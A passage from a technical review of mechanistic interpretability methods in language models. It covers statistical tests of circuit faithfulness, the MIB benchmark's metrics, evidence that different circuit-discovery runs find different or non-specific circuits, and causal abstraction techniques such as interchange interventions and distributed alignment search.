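A score such as 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary circuit would get. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

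- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to get the higher score. The test allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. Any relation means that task information survives outside the circuit.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

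They applied the tests to two compiled Tracr models, whose circuits are known, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models. One of the four, in a model with two attention layers, completes repeated text ("Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs…") by induction.

| Circuit | Prompts on which the circuit beat the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
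| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

(For Docstring, the main text reports a pass on minimality, but the appendix reports a fail, with fewer than half of the edges distinguishable from irrelevant ones.)

The minimality failures are more informative than the equivalence failures. The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit outscores the model, so a circuit that always scored slightly lower would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. For minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result that every head matters, because that team tested heads rather than edges and looked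 for a favourable K for each one. Passes on equivalence and independence also need caution, because a circuit passes when the data show no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real one.

Two easier tests compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four circuits also did more damage than knocking out the same number of random edges from the rest of the model.

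However, for IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. This happened when the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, but not with zero ablation. Patching the entire model reproduces the corrupted run, whereas patching only the circuit makes its activations inconsistent with those in the rest of the model. The damage from a knockout is therefore a poor measure of how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

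### A benchmark for circuit-finding methods

All of these tests evaluate one circuit at a time. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares the methods that find circuits, using the same prompts, corrupted prompts and ablation for every method. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

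Each method ranks the model's edges or nodes. Mueller and colleagues take circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measure the faithfulness f of each. They summarise the resulting curve with two scores, where k is the circuit's share of the edges:

circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, from k = 0 to 1 (higher is better)

circuit–model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, from k = 0 to 1 (0 is best)

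Three imaginary methods show the difference:

| Faithfulness up to half of the edges | Faithfulness beyond that | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

CPR rewards overshoot, so a method whose circuits outperform the model scores higher than one whose circuits match it exactly. This makes CPR useful for finding the parts that help the model do a task. CMD penalises overshoot and undershoot equally, so it is better for describing everything the model does, including what counts against the right answer.

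*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalize a method for finding parts that contribute negatively. Suppose the full model scores 3, the top-ranked part contributes 3 and the second contributes −2. Adding the second part, which is the next most important, cuts the circuit's faithfulness from 1 to 1/3. The objection is sound for small circuits, but the penalty disappears once the circuit includes the weaker positive parts that offset the negative one.

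A larger problem is that both scores give little weight to small circuits, the only ones people can hope to read. Circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover just 2% of the range of circuit sizes. By Mueller and colleagues' formula, a method gets a CMD of about 0.03 if its circuits recover nothing below 5% of the edges and everything from 5% up. That is as good as many of the best results, some of which follow (lower is better).

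| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard ARC questions, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG, which approximates exact patching of each edge, did best on average on both scores. Exact patching itself did better than EAP-IG on GPT-2 small but far worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few prompts, and that scoring edges one at a time misses interactions between edges. Ranking whole nodes did badly, partly because including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges.

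Methods that searched with patching from the paired prompts also beat methods that used means or optimal constants. The evaluation patches from the same prompts, so a method does better when its search matches the test, as with the Tracr model.

The benchmark includes one model trained to use a known IOI circuit, so a method's ranking of edges can be checked directly. The score is the probability that an edge in the circuit ranks above one outside it, and guessing would score 0.5. A variant of EAP-IG that averages over activations scored 0.81, the usual version 0.71, and exact patching only 0.28. A separate track tests methods for matching parts of a model to the variables of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search did best there, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activations.

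*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) improved on these results by combining three variants of EAP with a method that learns which edges to prune. It reported the lowest CMD and the highest CPR on the public leaderboard in October 2025. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the benchmark to test RelP, which replaces integrated gradients with a different way of assigning credit. It took its comparison scores from the original benchmark paper, so it doesn't establish whether RelP beats the combined method.

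### What a high score licenses

A high faithfulness score shows that the circuit can produce the output on these prompts when the rest of the model is ablated in a particular way. It does not show that the full model relies on the circuit, because the ablation itself may activate it. In the self-repair example, Y = p + 0.8q, where q = 1 − p is the backup. On an ordinary run, p is 1 and q is 0, so Y is 1. Ablating p sets it to 0, which raises q to 1 and makes Y 0.8. A circuit containing only q therefore recovers 80% of the output, even though q contributes nothing on an ordinary run.

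| Circuit | Output | Faithfulness | Largest completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | 1 | 100% | 0.8 |
| q alone | 0.8 | 80% | 1 |
| p and q | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The circuit that contains only the backup, q, is 80% faithful, although q contributes nothing when the full network does the task. The backup switches on only because the test has removed p. A researcher who found this circuit first and checked only faithfulness could write a detailed and accurate account of a mechanism the network doesn't ordinarily use.

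The completeness test reveals the mistake, because removing q from both the circuit and the network drops the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the network's at 1. Still, a circuit can meet all three criteria and contain a part that is not in use on ordinary runs. The circuit with both p and q is faithful and complete, and it is also minimal because q matters once p is removed. Finding out that q is idle on ordinary runs requires looking at its activation on one.

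## Whether a task has one circuit, and a circuit one task

More than one circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal for the same task. If two circuits with different parts score equally well, the scores are no reason to call either one the mechanism. Conversely, a circuit that matters for one task may matter just as much for every other task, and finding it would then reveal little about how the model does the first.

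### Four properties

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the chosen criteria. Suppose a network computes the same number in part a and in part b, and outputs the larger of the two. Either part alone is perfectly faithful, as in Wang and colleagues' hypothetical example of two parallel mechanisms, so we can't use faithfulness or size to choose between the circuits {a} and {b}.

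A method for finding circuits is stable if it returns the same circuit when a researcher draws new prompts or changes an arbitrary setting. Suppose two parts have average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, and each effect varies independently between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. A method that keeps the part with the larger average effect in a sample of 100 prompts will keep the weaker part about 39% of the time, even though there is a right answer. In the first example, a method that always broke ties in favour of a would be perfectly stable, although the explanation is not identifiable.

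A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter on each example of the task. If one prompt depends on parts a and b, another on a and c, and a third on a and d, only a recurs, which is half of each prompt's circuit, and collecting more prompts won't change that.

A circuit is specific if removing it harms its own task more than other tasks. For example, an MLP block might put tokens into a form that later layers can use. If removing it lowers accuracy by 60 points on addition and by the same amount on every other task, the block is necessary for addition but not specific to it.

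Researchers usually compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across the two. The index looks low even when the overlap is large. Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their parts when the index is 0.56, and about 37% when it is 0.23.

### Every explanation of a small network

Some networks are small enough for a researcher to check every candidate explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) began with a network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. They trained it to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates produce XOR, such as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), or (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). These formulas always give the same output but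 use different intermediate steps, so they are competing explanations of what the neurons compute.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 with perfect accuracy. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that were consistent from layer to layer. The circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for the formulas' intermediate values, meaning that overwriting the neurons changed the output exactly as overwriting the values would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

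Researchers can interpret even a single neuron in more than one way. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if the threshold is 1.5, but nothing in the activations favours either threshold.

The counts partly reflect lenient criteria. A circuit qualified if it was accurate, even if it was not minimal, so two of the 85 may differ only by a connection that has no effect. On the other hand, the search left out interpretations in which several neurons together represent one gate, which lowers the counts. Méloux and colleagues also considered preferring the sparsest circuit, but in their experiments this did not narrow the options to one explanation.

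Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from the algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction was not significant beyond four gates. Language models learn many tasks with the same weights, so the problem may be less severe in them, though this experiment can't show by how much.

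A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network.

Whether a network's behavior needs a single explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants only to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that lets them do so, but finding out which steps the network takes would require stricter criteria.

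### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

Nobody can list every circuit in GPT-2, but researchers can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, and set everything outside the circuit to zero. Their training objective rewarded circuits that had few edges, could do the task alone and, when removed, left the rest of the model unable to do it. After finding one circuit, they searched again with an added penalty for reusing its edges.

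On IOI they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041. Each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. On the other tasks they tried, the index was between 0.05 and 0.11. In 20 searches on IOI, only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Without the penalty, when the searches differed only in their random starting values, 20 edges appeared in all the circuits.

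Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task are active at once in the ordinary model, unlike backup heads, which take over when others fail. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for low overlap. When they removed the first circuit's edges from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The second circuit therefore cannot do the task once the first is removed from the full model. Either both circuits depend on the 96 edges they share, or the second works only when the rest of the model is set to zero.

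With only the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits, the model answered more than 90% of prompts correctly. Chen and colleagues then searched for the smallest circuit within these 11 edges and found one with three edges that was right on 86.7% of prompts. It runs from the embedding to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of any name they attend to. In the three-edge circuit, nothing feeds this head's query or key, so it should attend equally to every position. The repeated name would then count twice and lose more of its score, so the other name would score higher. If this inference is right, the circuit succeeds by a kind of counting. In the full model, the same head attends to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers its score. The circuit's score of 86.7% would then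 be evidence that the weights contain a usable shortcut, but little evidence of how GPT-2 usually chooses the name.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If the logit difference is a sum of many small contributions, different subsets of them can reach the same total. Suppose 40 edges each add 0.1 and the task needs a total of 1. Any ten edges are enough, so there are about 848 million ten-edge circuits, and the 40 edges can be split into four that share no edges. All these circuits are portions of one sum, so it would be misleading to call them 848 million mechanisms.

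Circuits found for the same task vary less under a stricter criterion. Chen and colleagues used another method that also learns the edges by gradient descent. When the circuits had to produce only the right name on IOI, they shared 35 of the 644 edges that appeared in at least one circuit. This rose to 226 of 787 when the circuits had to match the model's whole distribution over next tokens. Part of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from testing so little of the model's output.

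### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

Yavuz found similar alternatives among neurons by testing every subset of a small group. His second experiment, modelled on a demonstration by the company Goodfire, used questions that combine two facts. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the model has to link the film to Simba and Simba to Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. He wanted the model to prefer "Simba" to "Scar".

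Patching all 12 neurons switched the preference on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then patched each of the 4,096 subsets of the group. The smallest subset that switched the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. Among the questions that the full group switched, there were two subsets with no neuron in common that could each switch the preference alone on 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

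Separate subsets were common when the model gave the right answer only a small lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead of less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this exploratory, because he chose the threshold of 4 after seeing the results for one model.

The same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3.5, any four neurons can switch the answer, so the group contains three non-overlapping sets that can each do it. If the lead is 7.5, switching the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. In the experiment, a scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted the effects of subsets fairly well (R² between 0.84 and 0.90). The separate subsets may therefore be interchangeable portions of one cumulative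 effect, like the subsets of 40 edges, rather than separate mechanisms.

The groups were fairly specific. Patching the same neurons reduced the lead by more than 150% on their own question but by only 9% to 18% on a different one. Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores of the two answers' first tokens and did not check them by letting the model write out an answer. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-fact question also reduced the lead substantially, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer in general.

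### Circuits that change with the sample

Non-uniqueness would matter less if the usual methods always found the same circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested whether EAP-IG does, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. They drew 100 new sets from each set of prompts by sampling with replacement, found a circuit for each new set and compared the circuits in pairs.

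Circuits found on redrawn sets of old prompts overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Agreement was higher for circuits found on newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). Redrawing old prompts shouldn't change a circuit more than generating new ones, so these averages are probably not strictly comparable. For example, the paraphrases did not cover subject–verb agreement. The circuits from the redrawn sets were also poor, on average giving a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts.

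To find out where the variation comes from, Méloux and colleagues patched every edge in GPT-2 small on every IOI prompt. Even these exact effects varied across prompts, typically with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Under EAP, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an uncertainty of about 10%. That is enough precision to find the strongest edges, but not to rank the many edges near the cut-off, where a small error can change which ones are included in the circuit.

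Changing the method's settings can alter the circuit it finds more than changing the prompts does. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG selected 28 edges. When the researchers took the median over prompts instead of the sum, and patched from paired prompts instead of using means, it selected 10. The two circuits shared only 3 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet they disagreed with the full model on similar shares of prompts, 19% and 20%.

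On IOI, the same change of settings produced circuits of seven and six edges that shared two edges (an index of 0.182). The six-edge circuit shared only one edge (an index of 0.071) with a nine-edge circuit from a variant that computes the gradient only at the two original prompts, not at blends between them. These results don't show whether good circuits are unique, because all three circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

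Other methods have arbitrary settings too. ACDC finds circuits automatically by working backwards from the output and removing edges when doing so changes the output little. It visits the heads of each layer in numerical order, although the numbering has no meaning. When Chen and colleagues changed the order, the resulting IOI circuits averaged 353 edges each but had only 174 in common out of 608.

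Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report how much it changes when the prompts are resampled. However, they count all edges equally, and they acknowledge that a circuit could have a stable core even if its peripheral edges change.

### When different circuits are one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found such a core. They asked whether models use different mechanisms for common and rare tokens. In their main task, the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C again, and the model has to produce D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data and added a mixed condition. They then ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

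The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but they worked across bands. The edges that ACDC had selected for only one band also improved performance on the others. The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. When the researchers swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, the model could use one band's activations in place of another's. The circuits for subject–verb agreement, which they tested less thoroughly, also differed but worked across bands.

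Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences between circuits come from the search. When several edges can carry the same information, the model can do without any one of them, and ACDC has to remove some and keep others. Small differences between samples can affect which edges it keeps. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a token from the prompt or ignoring the prompt and giving a memorised answer. In six trained models, ablation first confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Their tests then detected differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

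Transfer between bands would not by itself show that there is only one mechanism. In the network that outputs the larger of a and b, the circuits {a} and {b} both work on every input, although they are separate copies. The shared core is better evidence, because it shows that the edges on which the circuits differ contribute little. Chen and colleagues similarly found that 11 shared edges were enough to answer more than 90% of IOI prompts correctly. In both studies, the circuits differ greatly but share a small core that accounts for most of their performance, although the studies draw different conclusions from this.

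The way researchers run a circuit can hide these differences. Some keep every outgoing edge of each part in the circuit, which restores connections that the method had removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. Their conclusion covers only circuits made of edges between components, so specialisation could still exist at particular token positions or among features within a component.

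### When one circuit is several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to treat a mixture of mechanisms as a single mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately produced such mixtures, including one that combined addition with entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads, for example, that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, and then has to name the object in box D. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

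| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixed prompts is at least as faithful on each task as the circuit found for that task alone, so its scores would not reveal that it contains two mechanisms. Comparing its edges with those of the single-task circuits does reveal this, since 15% are shared only with the addition circuit, 55% only with the entity binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

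The same thing could happen within a task if the model processes some examples of the task differently. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks by changing the sentence structure, the number of items or the subject matter, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested each circuit on other variants of its task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer to a variant if it was less faithful there than the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

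| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Whether a task has one mechanism seems to depend on the task. In one of the largest entity-binding failures, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit found on prompts that ask about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Sequence-completion circuits transferred every time. Sequence completion is a copying task much like the main task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

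The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way failure is ambiguous, because one variant's mechanism might include the other's, or the two might overlap only partly. A circuit limited to 5% of the edges could also omit parts that a harder variant needs, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both. Structural overlap doesn't help to distinguish these cases. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer at all.

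Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples before looking for circuits. They compute an attribution score for every edge on each example, cluster examples with similar scores and find a separate circuit for each cluster. The method needs no labels, and the resulting circuits were faithful on different examples. Since attribution scores for single prompts are noisy, a cluster may reflect errors in the estimate as well as the model's computation, and the researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

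### Consistent circuits that are not specific

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured consistency and specificity in the same circuits. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. Instead of averaging scores over prompts, they found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task by taking the top 10% of parts. The task's circuit then consists of every part that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. With S for the task's circuit and Cᵢ for the circuit of example i,

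reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If three examples have the circuits {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, S is {a} and reuse is 50%. For specificity, they zero-ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

They did all this with components as the parts and again with single MLP neurons, using two discovery methods, EAP-IG and RelP. To calculate "necessity" in the table, they took the accuracy lost by removing the circuit, subtracted the accuracy lost by removing the same number of random parts of the same kinds, and divided the result by the original accuracy.

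| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits found with EAP-IG recur from example to example and matter for most tasks. However, removing a task's own circuit reduces performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but they cover only a small part of what matters on any one example. This difference between component and neuron circuits holds for both discovery methods and both kinds of ablation.

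There are exceptions. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged. Removing the Boolean logic circuit had little effect with either kind of part, partly because some models were not far above chance on the task to begin with. The addition circuit had components specific to addition. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

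The size of the circuits explains some of the lack of specificity. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit made of the top 10% has about 24 components. For addition, an average of 23.7 of the components EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Removing such a circuit removes nearly every MLP block in the model, and it would be surprising if the model could still do any task after that. The circuits have more room to differ in Llama-3.2-3B, where the top 10% is 70 components and the model has only 28 MLP blocks, but the gap there was still −0.6 points.

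### Why circuits of different tasks overlap

Li and Subramani consider whether the shared components do general-purpose work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One head attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, a common pattern unrelated to any particular task. The other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task. The researchers did not analyse the MLP blocks, so most of the shared components remain unexplained.

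This reading casts doubt on some earlier claims that two tasks share an algorithm. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, other researchers found that 78% of the attention heads in the IOI circuit also belonged to the circuit for a task about coloured objects. But Li and Subramani found large overlaps even between the circuits for addition and science questions, so overlap could equally mean that both tasks need the same basic components.

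The parts may also be too large to tell tasks apart. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and if addition uses some of them and science questions use others, both circuits will include the block. The neuron circuits of most tasks have almost no overlap, which supports this explanation. Some machinery may still be general-purpose, because even the neuron circuits were only partly specific to their tasks. Gemma 2 2B still lost 26% to 31% of its accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks when another task's neuron or feature circuit was removed.

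Smaller parts create the opposite difficulty, because their consistency across examples can be low even when the mechanism stays the same. If certain neurons represent "Mary", they should matter when the answer is "Mary" and not when it is "Anna", even if the model follows the same steps both times. Li and Subramani found evidence of this using the learned features of sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They infer that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from one example to the next. If so, no method can describe the mechanism with a fixed list of parts.

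Noise in the discovery methods is a poor explanation for the overlap, since random errors would make the circuits of different tasks less alike. Systematic bias is a more serious concern. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for components, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so a circuit's components depended more on the method than on the task. In the Gemma models, EAP-IG chose mostly MLP blocks, while RelP chose more attention heads and found circuits with specificity gaps of about 13 points. The methods can disagree without either being wrong, because noising and denoising can find different parts even when the measurements are exact. Li and Subramani ran RelP in the denoising direction, from the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averages over points between the two prompts.

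Redundancy in the network partly explains why a task can have several circuits, but not why ablating one task's circuit harms other tasks. If several edges carry the same information, a search can keep any of them, as ACDC seems to have done on the copying task. But redundancy, like self-repair, makes ablation less harmful. Ablating the component circuits from EAP-IG instead caused large losses, both on the task itself and on unrelated tasks. This would happen if the tasks share components but use different neurons within them.

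## Matching a network to an algorithm: causal abstraction

Researchers can show that a circuit's parts matter for a task, suffice for it and are specific to it without knowing what the parts compute. To support a claim about computation, they write down an algorithm with named intermediate values, propose where in the network each value sits, and check whether changing the activations there has the same effect as changing the values in the algorithm. The theory behind this procedure is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that we already know every low-level causal fact about a network because we have its weights, but we lack a simpler description that is still true of it.

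An algorithm, in this theory, is a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones. It is a causal abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's states into values of those variables so that

translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

In the strictest version, constructive abstraction, each variable has its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none.

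### Swapping an intermediate value

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first forms s = a + b in a group of neurons L and then adds c. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

1. Run the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations of L.
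2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but insert the saved activations when the computation reaches L.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. With s = 9 from the source and c = 3 from the base, its output is 12.
4. Check whether the network's output is also 12.

This is ordinary activation patching applied to the network, except that the algorithm determines in advance which answer the network must give to match it. Here that answer is 12, which is not the correct sum for either input (6 and 15), so a patch that merely damages the network is unlikely to produce it.

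This pair of inputs is a poor test of rival hypotheses, though. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of the base's three numbers with those from the source raises the total by 6. A source whose numbers differ from the base's by three different amounts would distinguish the hypotheses.

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (10, 0, 7) |
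|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 8 |
| a + c | 12 | 19 |
| a only | 9 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 17 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore swap between many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Even an IIA of 100% doesn't show that L has added a and b. If L holds the two numbers separately and a later layer adds them, every swap of L has the same result as if L held the sum. The algorithm is still a correct abstraction, because one can translate the pair (4, 5) into 9. Swapping only some of L's neurons could reveal that L holds the numbers separately.

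An early application, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), compared networks with an algorithm for deciding whether one artificial sentence entails or contradicts another. A model based on BERT, an older Google language model, matched parts of the algorithm, while a simpler network matched none of it. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), the BERT model answered correctly about 90% of the time but only partially represented the relation between matching phrases, such as "stale bread" in one sentence and "bread" in the other. The paper proposed training the network on the swaps themselves so that it would represent these relations fully.

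### Searching for the variable

A variable need not have neurons of its own. Suppose two neurons hold mixtures of s and c:

h₁ = 0.8s − 0.6c

h₂ = 0.6s + 0.8c

The next layer computes 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals s + c. The table shows swaps from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3).

| What is swapped | New h₁, h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6, 4.2 | 6 |
| h₁ | 3.6, 4.2 | 6.6 |
| h₂ | 0.6, 10.2 | 14.4 |
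| The direction (0.8, 0.6) | 5.4, 7.8 | 12 |

Neither neuron holds s, but a direction does. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions by learning a rotation of the activation space. (Strictly, it learns an orthogonal matrix, which can also reflect the space.)

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable should occupy.
2. Multiply the base and source activations by a matrix W, which starts out arbitrary.
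3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the network and compare its answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.
5. Adjust W by gradient descent to make the answers agree, leaving the network's own weights alone.
6. Measure IIA on swaps that the search did not use.

If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own coordinates, and some swaps insert values from several sources at once.

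DAS never constructs the full translation from network states to variables. Researchers take a high IIA as evidence that one exists. The search also selects for swaps that produce the predicted output, even if they act through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. DAS found the dormant pathway in GPT-2 small this way.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a different test called causal scrubbing. It replaces every activation that, under the hypothesis, could change without affecting performance, and checks that performance does stay the same. An interchange intervention instead changes a value and checks that the output changes to match.

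Suppose the hypothesis is that L depends only on a + b, that another group, R, depends only on c, and that nothing else matters. To scrub the input (1, 2, 3):

1. For L, pick a random input with the same a + b, such as (0, 3, 8), and use its activation.
2. For R, pick a random input with the same c, such as (7, 5, 3).
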